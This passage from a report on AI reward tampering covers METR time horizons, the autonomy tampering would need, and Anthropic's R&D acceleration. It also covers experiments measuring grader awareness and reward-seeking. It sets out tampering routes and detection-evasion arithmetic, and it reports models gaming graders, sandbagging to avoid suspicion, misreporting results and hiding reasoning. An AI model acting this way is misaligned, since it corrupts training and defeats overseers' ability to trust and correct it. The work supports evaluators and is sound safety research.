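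A working week is about 40 hours, a little over three times the estimate for Opus 4.6. But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the older model may already have been capable of a week's work when METR tested it. The evidence for rapid growth is much better than the evidence for any one model's ability.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

That interval is wide mainly because the suite has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) added that the choice of tasks alone often made estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and that no task was longer than 30 hours. The upper end of the Opus 4.6 interval was more than twice as long as the longest task.

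Near-saturation makes this worse, because locating the point where a model succeeds half the time requires tasks that it often fails, and few such tasks were left for the best models. For this reason, Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. Adding long tasks helps. When METR raised their number from 14 to 31, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The November suite adds still more long tasks, but their lengths are estimates.

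Human times are uncertain for shorter tasks too. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the January tasks use experts' estimates instead of measured times, usually because too few people succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals on horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all tasks alike shifts the trend without changing its slope. The analysis could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the slope.

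Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption, that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. They re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI models and let the data determine the shape of the relationship. Difficulty rose almost in a straight line over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Improving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Their method predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did, particularly for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They did not dispute the exponential growth, and the correction matters less for current models, whose horizons are far above the flat region. But it is another reason to distrust 95% and 99% horizons, which for current models can fall within or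 below that region.

### Clean tasks and real work

Every task in the original suite has clear instructions and an answer that a program can check, unlike most paid work. Kwa and colleagues tested whether this mattered by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources were limited or the environment changed during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but they had improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

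The November update includes tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two statements are hard to reconcile fully, but both place current models near the threshold at best. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

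Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored the models' work on tasks such as graphic design and research planning against the standards that Epoch applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work, so the score does not mean that the models could do 65% of the job. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

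Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capability. The test is demanding and gets harder by design. Hong and colleagues had already removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

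Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the most sweeping version of this criticism. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work, Naam calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also calculates that the best model available on 1 September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

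Part of this gap may come from how the comparison was made. Naam inferred the METR horizons from Epoch's capability index rather than using ones METR had measured. If some internal tasks are impossible as written, they also limit the success rate at every task length, which can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. The gap may also depend on whose working time defines a task's length. When METR tested fixes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI counts its employees' time, the same job will look much shorter there than on METR's scale. These explanations could account for much of the 33-fold difference, but they give no reason to think that models do as well on an engineer's ordinary work as on METR's tasks.

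Both kinds of evidence matter for tampering. Getting into a protected system resembles METR's clean tasks, because the agent can usually tell at once whether a command has worked. Choosing a false reward that the developer's staff will not notice is closer to the judgement tasks, where the agent gets no such feedback and current models are weaker.

### How much autonomy tampering requires

How capable a model must be to tamper with its reward depends on where the reward is and what the model can already change. If the coding agent that converts dates is allowed to edit the folder containing its scoring program, one command can make the program return 1 every time. A person could do this in a minute. The experimental models of 2024 managed this kind of edit when GPT-4o had a horizon of about six minutes, by METR's later estimate.

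If the developer copies the checking program into the sandbox only after the agent exits, the agent has to predict which tools the checker will use, alter one of them and make sure it still appears to work. If the rewards are stored on another network, the agent must also escape the sandbox, obtain an account that can write to the store, identify the right records and change them without crashing the training run.

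The table applies METR's formula to these three cases. The human times are illustrative assumptions, and the second model has the same steepness β as the 12-hour model.

| What the agent must do | Assumed human time | Chance with a 12-hour horizon | Chance with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a scoring program it may write to | 1 minute | 98% | 99% |
| Alter the sandbox to deceive a later check | 4 hours | 66% | 80% |
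| Reach and change rewards on another network | 40 hours | 33% | 50% |

More than tripling the horizon makes almost no difference in the first row, because systems have long had the ability required there, and the only remaining obstacles are access and inclination. A longer horizon matters a good deal in the last row.

A change in access can matter far more than either. If someone wrongly gives the agent permission to write to the stored rewards, a 40-hour job may become a one-minute job. This 2,400-fold reduction is equivalent to about eleven doublings of the horizon, which would take more than three years at 3.6 months each. A model that the developer's staff use to work on training code therefore needs separate attention, because it may start with access that a sandboxed model would need days to gain.

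The percentages in the last two rows are probably too high for a well-defended system. Kwa and colleagues included only tasks that somebody had completed, but there may be no way to tamper with a protected reward, however long the agent's horizon. An evaluator should therefore separately estimate the chance that such a way exists. Time limits also make tampering harder. If each episode ends after an hour and the sandbox is then erased, the agent has to finish within that hour or find somewhere to save its progress.

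The evaluator also has to decide whose time to count. An engineer who built the training system might change a stored reward in ten minutes, while an equally skilled outsider might need several hours to find it. A model that has spent weeks on the same code, with notes from earlier sessions, is closer to the engineer. Several agents that share their findings could get further than any of them alone.

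### Repeated attempts and exposed failures

A 50% chance of success is low for an employee whose work has to be right the first time, but it may be enough for a system that can try again. If attempts were independent, a model with a 50% chance on each would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

In METR's data, a model's repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian looked at cases where one model had tried one task repeatedly. If the runs were independent, they would all have had the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. A 50% success rate at some task length therefore largely means that the model reliably completes some tasks of that length and reliably fails others.

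To allow for this, Nguyen and Fithian draw a separate success probability for each model-task pair from a beta distribution, with a parameter ρ for the correlation between runs. With an average success rate of 50% and an illustrative ρ of 0.5, the chance of at least one success in five attempts falls to 75%, from 97% for independent runs. If every run on a task had the same outcome, the chance would stay at 50% regardless of the number of attempts.

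Reinforcement learning weakens this protection in two ways. First, a training run contains many thousands of episodes on different tasks, so an agent that fails in one sandbox may later work in another with a weaker barrier. Second, the agent's weights change during the run. If one episode in a thousand ends in successful tampering, a run of 10,000 episodes will contain about ten successes, and the update after each one makes the same behaviour more likely. A route well beyond a model's 50% horizon can therefore matter during training. During an evaluation, the weights stay fixed and the correlation between attempts applies in full.

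Repetition helps much less if a failure can expose the attempt. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that it fails and somebody notices. In the remaining cases, the attempt fails unnoticed and the model can try again. If these chances stay the same from one attempt to the next, the probability of success before detection is

$$\frac{s}{s+d}$$

When s is 50% and the developer notices every failure, the model has a 50% chance of succeeding overall, because the first failure ends the run. If the developer notices only one failure in ten, d is 5% and the overall chance rises to 91%. Better logging can therefore offset a large gain in ability, provided that someone reads the logs and stops the run. But agents often run into refused commands in ordinary work, so a failed attempt to open the wrong file may not stand out.

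A model that succeeds in altering its reward can also be caught later, if the developer notices the change. To affect training for long, the change has to pass every check made in that time. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of twenty independent checks, it has a 36% chance of passing them all. If the chance per check is 99%, the overall chance is 82%. Tampering that has to stay hidden therefore depends on a model's reliability at 99% and above, where METR's curve is least informative. It also depends on the model's judgement about what reviewers will notice, which automatically scored tasks do not test.

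## Measuring how much of AI development models carry out

A model gets direct access to training code when the developer's staff assign it work on that code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company came to delegate this work. Until 2023 its staff wrote all their own code. They then copied snippets from chatbots, later let coding agents edit whole files, and now use agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. The more AI development a company delegates, the more often a model is likely to write training code, build a grader or run an experiment that shapes a later model.

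### Whose reward the model could change

The reward that such a model could tamper with is usually a successor's. Suppose an engineer asks Claude to speed up a grader for the next Claude model, and Claude rewrites the grader so that it passes faulty answers. The next model would be trained on false rewards, but the weights of the Claude that made the edit wouldn't change.

When Africa and Ting calculate the incentive to manipulate a reward, they assume that the agent that inflates the reward also receives it. A model that inflates a successor's reward receives none of it, so it would have no reason to do this if it cared only about its own reward.

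A model might still tamper with its successor's reward for other reasons. If an engineer asks for a higher training score by the morning, loosening the grader is the quickest way to comply, and a model that learned to exploit graders in its own training could carry the habit into its work. A model might also want its successor to share its dispositions. An honest mistake would not be tampering, but it can do the successor the same harm.

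An edit can sometimes affect the later training of the model that made it. This can happen when staff use an early checkpoint of a model that is still in training, or when the developer later trains the model on records of its internal work. An evaluator should therefore ask which checkpoint did the work and whether its training had finished.

### Counting code and research

The best-known measure is the share of code that models write. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. A widely shared post claimed, based on this figure, that 80% of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrected that claim, explaining that the figure is a share of code rather than of engineers.

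*When AI builds itself* adds that the average engineer ships eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Research has not become eight times as fast. Models may write more lines for the same function, and people build things they would once have skipped because code now takes less effort to write. Even if every line were as useful as before, research output would not rise eightfold, because research also needs ideas, experiments and discussion. If coding and all other work counted equally and multiplied together, eight times as much code would multiply a researcher's output by √8, or about 2.8.

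Anthropic also thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain, according to the website tokenfeed. When the company polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had roughly quadrupled their output, according to gentic.news. Anthropic believed the true increase was somewhat lower.

Code counts also don't measure research judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at points in real research sessions where people had found it hard to know what to do. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The experiment tested only single decisions at these difficult points, so it is weak evidence of how well Claude would direct a whole project.

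The first of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, is the share of the work of building the next models that AI does instead of people. Anthropic published a snapshot of its own figures and expected them to shift if developers coordinated on the pace of their work. This share comes closer to measuring research progress than a count of code does, but it depends on where the company draws the line between doing a task and helping with it.

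### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast Anthropic's models improve and then estimate how much of that speed comes from AI. METR did this from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the processing power used for training), headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models free for the analysis.

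METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was "developing" its systems twice as quickly, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks.

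The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two.

The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models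 are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions add up, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in pace, and Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the largest of these. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try many more of them.

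Employees gave a much higher number for their own work. In informal Slack emoji polls, they said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by as much, because an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait days for computing power, and ten quick experiments may find nothing.

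METR also reported that AI working without human help could not yet make major advances in the central parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. For reward tampering, this current limit is at least as important as the 1.9 figure, because it suggests that people still work closely on those parts of training. It does not show whether they read every change a model makes there.

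### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

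METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is especially hard for outsiders to assess, because the benchmark trend can show that progress sped up but not why.

Another gap is that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a role at Anthropic and declined a job offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

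### Other explanations for the faster pace

The benchmark trend has a possible explanation other than AI assistance. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread running since 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) responds to METR that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's trend shows no such break until late 2025, so Anthropic may have had the same one-off gain later.

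Another possibility is a sudden jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different selections of models and found that a large jump with the Mythos family, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits well. METR had argued against a jump alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single step at Mythos, but that the newer internal models make this view hard to maintain. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

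METR and nostalgebraist disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that causes other than AI may have contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but they disagree about why the pace has stayed high since. METR's evidence on that point is not public. The public data therefore supports a real acceleration of uncertain size much better than it supports any particular estimate of how much AI contributed.

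If METR is right about AI's share, people's work must have sped up far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out from public information, without having taken part in METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version. Cotra treats a model's overall capability as the product of training compute and software improvements that make better use of it. The growth rates of the two then add:

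$$g_{\text{total}} = g_{\text{software}} + g_{\text{compute}}$$

If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total requires software progress to speed up by a factor of

$$2 + \frac{g_{\text{compute}}}{g_{\text{software}}}$$

where both rates are the earlier ones. The factor is 3 if software and compute used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if software contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

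Software progress in turn needs both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these are equally important, and the compute for experiments does not also speed up, output grows with the square root of labour, so multiplying output by 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the present figure at around 10 and stresses that it is very uncertain. This is close to the 12 from the Slack polls, but the two figures only weakly support each other, because one comes from a simple model and the other from emoji responses.

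A tenfold rise in effective labour would bear directly on tampering because it would greatly increase the number of changes to check. Unless review sped up by a similar amount, probably with models doing much of it, each change would get less attention.

### The argument over automated research

Anthropic publishes risk reports with its assessment of how dangerous its models are and the evidence for it. In the February 2026 report, the company said there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

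The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so respondents who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as those who put it at 45%.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found other problems with the staff survey. Five participants first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. Anthropic said these participants had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic still reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups,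 though it had only summaries of them. It also objected that Anthropic had told staff, in the survey's title and introduction, that the survey's purpose was to rule out a dangerous level of capability.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported that conclusion, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

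Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR's most relevant objection to this threshold was that progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. That arrangement would also give models extensive access to training code. A model could change a reward without being able to replace a researcher, since one accepted edit may be enough.

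The August report covered the period up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the report said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into production. ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but less confidently, because its best task-based tests had also become too easy.

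The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

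Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of 2 as an early-warning threshold. According to Cotra's summary of the July version, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because a developer can improve its models very quickly while they remain unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

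Cotra goes further and reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Whether it has done so depends partly on the baseline. METR compared current progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic may have been unusually slow for some of that time, so double that rate could still be less than double its fastest sustained rate. The result could affect Anthropic's duties under its policy, but an evaluator would learn almost nothing from it about who can edit a grader.

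### From written code to a changed reward

None of these measures counts how often a model can change reward code without review. The closest, from Anthropic's September post, concerns how well staff can oversee and stop agents' actions on company systems, but it doesn't single out changes to reward code.

Suppose models write 95% of the code at one developer, where two people must read every change to a grader before it takes effect. At another, models write only 30%, but an agent can merge its own changes to graders. The second developer's rewards are far more exposed to tampering. Merged code is also only part of what sets a reward, and researchers often run experiments on code that nobody merges.

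According to tokenfeed, people at Anthropic still review the code. But a Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the problems that human reviewers missed, so human approval does not guarantee that a change is sound. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, describes a wider habit of checking progress scores, passed tests and model-written summaries instead of the work itself. That habit is particularly risky with graders, because a grader that has become too lenient raises the scores people are checking.

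An evaluator should therefore ask the developer for:

1. a list of everything that determines the reward of each model now in training, including code, settings, tasks, grader instructions and stored scores;
2. the number of changes to these items each month, how many of them models made, and whether a person read each change, read only a summary, left approval to another model or did not review it at all;
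3. the number of agents that can put such a change into effect without a person's approval, counting any permissions they could acquire;
4. the time between each change and its first review, and how much training used the changed reward in the meantime;
5. the results of a test in which staff plant faulty changes to graders and count how many the reviewers catch.

With these numbers, an evaluator could estimate how many bad changes get through. Suppose models make 400 changes a month to items that affect rewards, 1% of the changes are faulty, and review catches 90% of the faulty ones. The expected number that reach training is

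$$400 \times 0.01 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.4 \text{ per month}$$

or about five a year. If models made ten times as many changes and review stayed equally good, the number would rise to 48 a year. These figures are invented, and the calculation covers honest mistakes as well as tampering. Deliberate changes could be harder to catch, so the planted faults should include some that their makers have tried to hide.

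Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence applies only weakly to such counts. An estimate of algorithmic progress might help a competitor, but knowing what share of grader changes a person has read would be little help in training a better model. In September, Anthropic said it planned to give embedded outside evaluators access to systems and data comparable to that of its own risk teams. With that access, evaluators could collect most of these numbers themselves.

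## Testing whether a model thinks about its grader

A model can tamper with its reward on purpose only if it knows that something produces a score and has some idea how. The coding agent that converts dates might write tidier comments if it vaguely senses that somebody will judge its work. But to tamper with its reward, it has to work out that a program computes the score from test results, and where that program or those tests are.

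Some models search for these facts. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied unfinished versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. On tasks designed to reveal an interest in reward, these versions searched for the grader or read its code in up to a third of attempts. In one case, a hidden file named grader.py checked for text-processing code unrelated to the task, and the model added that code to its answer. This was reward hacking rather than tampering, because the model left the scoring process unchanged. But an agent trying to tamper would have learned from the same search which file to edit.

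### Four terms that are easy to confuse

| Term | Meaning | Example in the date-conversion task |
|---|---|---|
| Grader awareness | The model represents or reasons about how a grader will score its output | It guesses that hidden tests will cover leap years |
| Reward-seeking | The model acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against what users or developers want | It uses a coding style the user rejected because it thinks the grader prefers it |
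| Reward hacking | The model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or grader | It prints the expected outputs |
| Evaluation awareness | The model recognises a test and perhaps acts differently in it | It decides that the user is fictional and takes extra care to look honest |

A model can hack its reward without thinking about a grader, for example by habitually adding a marker that makes the testing tool skip difficult tests. It can also be aware of its grader and ignore it. A reward-seeker will do honest work as long as it believes that graders reward honest work, so its behaviour alone may never reveal its aim.

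Højmark and colleagues use "grader" broadly, to include a program that scores a test or monitors a model in use. Their definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect another goal, such as avoiding modification. The first could gain by tampering to raise its own reward, while the second might prefer to tamper to stop rewards from changing its weights.

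### What models write about their graders

Most current assistants write out their reasoning before they act, so the simplest method is to read it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives examples from early in that model's training. While writing a promotional post, the model listed what a grader would probably check, such as whether the post contained the discount code and no hashtags. Another time, it had to schedule a lesson for a date that, according to its browser, had already passed. It speculated that the grader's computer might be set to an earlier date, and did not ask the user about the problem.

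Anthropic found these passages concerning because they implied that the model, at that stage, prioritized appearing to succeed over actually succeeding. Anthropic saw no clear examples in the finished model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models did.

Written reasoning can also reveal a model planning around a possible check. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a model that gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model would need the same kind of judgement to keep a tampered reward from attracting attention.

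But models do not write down everything that affects their actions. On the tests aimed at reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, they took such actions without mentioning the grader. A model may also discuss its grader at length and then do what it would have done anyway.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, lists reasoning that the model doesn't write down as one of its three main concerns about Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that this newer model controls what appears in its written reasoning more reliably than almost all its predecessors. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the reasoning may become harder to monitor.

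### Looking for awareness inside the network

Researchers can also look for grader awareness in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Anthropic uses a tool called a natural language autoencoder to translate activations into short English descriptions.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of reinforcement-learning episodes and applied the tool at fifty random points in the model's output from each. A Claude-based classifier then judged whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, it found grader awareness even though the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In 0.5% of all sampled episodes, it judged grader awareness to be "exploitative", meaning that the model adapted its behaviour to game the grader. The 0.5% includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, where such reasoning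 may be harmless.

The 5% could be too low, because fifty points are a small part of a long episode. If awareness appeared at one point in a hundred, a random sample of fifty would miss it in about 60% of the episodes that contained it. The estimate could also be too high, because each episode offers fifty chances for a false alarm. If the tool and classifier together wrongly flagged just one description in a thousand, the share of episodes with at least one false alarm would be

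$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

Other experiments gave Anthropic some confidence that the awareness was not simply an artifact of the tool, but it did not trust the method to give precise rates. The result is good evidence that a model can be aware of its grader without writing about it, but a poor estimate of how often this happens. It is also an average over training, so it may not apply to the released model.

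Two weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, reported a more detailed investigation. The researchers compared coding environments where they thought a model was more likely to exploit a model-based grader with ones where they thought this less likely. Grader awareness was more common in the higher-risk group, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Digital Applied (2026), a website that summarised the system card, puts the rates in that group at about 24% for hidden awareness and 6% for exploitative awareness. The 24% is not directly comparable with the earlier 5% for Opus 4.8, which covered episodes from across that model's reinforcement learning.

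In the higher-risk environments, grader awareness increased as training went on. An automatic monitor of written reasoning also recorded an increase, but it flagged far fewer episodes than the activation tool did.

To test whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers weakened it. They compared the model's activations on a phrase about writing code and one about writing code for a grader, and used the difference to suppress the grader-related part of its activations while it worked. The model then hedged less about minor decisions, drew less attention to its own good conduct, and said less often that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, but its solutions changed little.

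This is better evidence than the detection rates, because it indicates that a representation of the grader helped the model earn reward. Training would tend to strengthen such a representation, which fits the rise Anthropic observed. But the effects were mostly on presentation, and Anthropic saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour when it suppressed the awareness. It did not test whether amplifying the awareness would make the model cheat more.

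Grader awareness was much less common in records of the model's real work inside Anthropic. When the researchers made training prompts look more like real work, the showy habits and the reward declined, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Something other than grader awareness must therefore also have contributed to those habits. The researchers ran all these tests on a version of the model that differed from the released one in important ways.

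Later system cards suggest that models have continued to think about their graders without a matching rise in cheating. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported "no new concerning alignment properties". In September, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 wrote about graders during training roughly as often as Opus 5 did on matched coding tasks. Fable 5.1 did this more often in agentic coding than in environments meant to train alignment. But its rate of successful cheating in training environments was at or near the lowest of any recent Claude model.

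### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that thinks about its grader might have acted the same way without that thought. Researchers can test this more directly by changing what the model believes the grader rewards and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match.

The obvious way to test whether a model thinks about its grader is to put the grader's preference in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of their study, describes asking a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But models may recognise this kind of set-up. In another prompt-based test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and chose the style that the user preferred.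 This could mean that the model cares about users, or that it thinks the real grader rewards siding with them.

Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore put the belief into the model's weights. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, from an imaginary world where the belief was true. They then fine-tuned the model on these documents (trained it a little further). The documents described what a grader rewarded but never showed an AI system acting on that information, because the model might have just copied such an example.

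Changing one belief was not enough for this test. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents about a fictional EU law that favoured a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style. A model that learns what the grader likes might similarly assume that users want the same thing.

The solution was to set the grader against another authority and fine-tune two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers style *f* and, say, users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use style *f*:

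$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here R is the share of answers in style *f*, G is the grader, D is the other authority, and ¬f is the opposite style.

Suppose the style is the list comprehension, a compact way to build a list in Python, and the alternative is an ordinary loop. The copy that believes the grader wants comprehensions uses them in 80% of its answers. The copy that believes users want them and the grader wants loops uses them in 30%. The grader gap is 80 − 30 = 50 percentage points, so the model favours the grader's preference. If the rates were reversed, the gap would be −50 points and the model would favour the users' preference. If the model gave both preferences equal weight, or ignored both, the gap would be zero.

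Percentage points work badly near 0% and 100%, where a rate has little room to move. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues therefore subtract the log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), instead of the rates. In the example, this gives

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 1.39 + 0.85 = 2.23$$

On this scale, a rise from 95% to 99% counts for about ten times as much as a rise from 50% to 54%.

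### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that aimed only to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They used three style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law. Each combination of style, pair of authorities and direction needed its own fine-tuned copy, for a total of 36 copies per checkpoint.

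Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved a promise, but smaller and mixed on two other tests, including the one with more realistic agentic programming. The researchers do not know why, but the model may have been less inclined to seek reward on those two tests, or may have recalled the documents less often.

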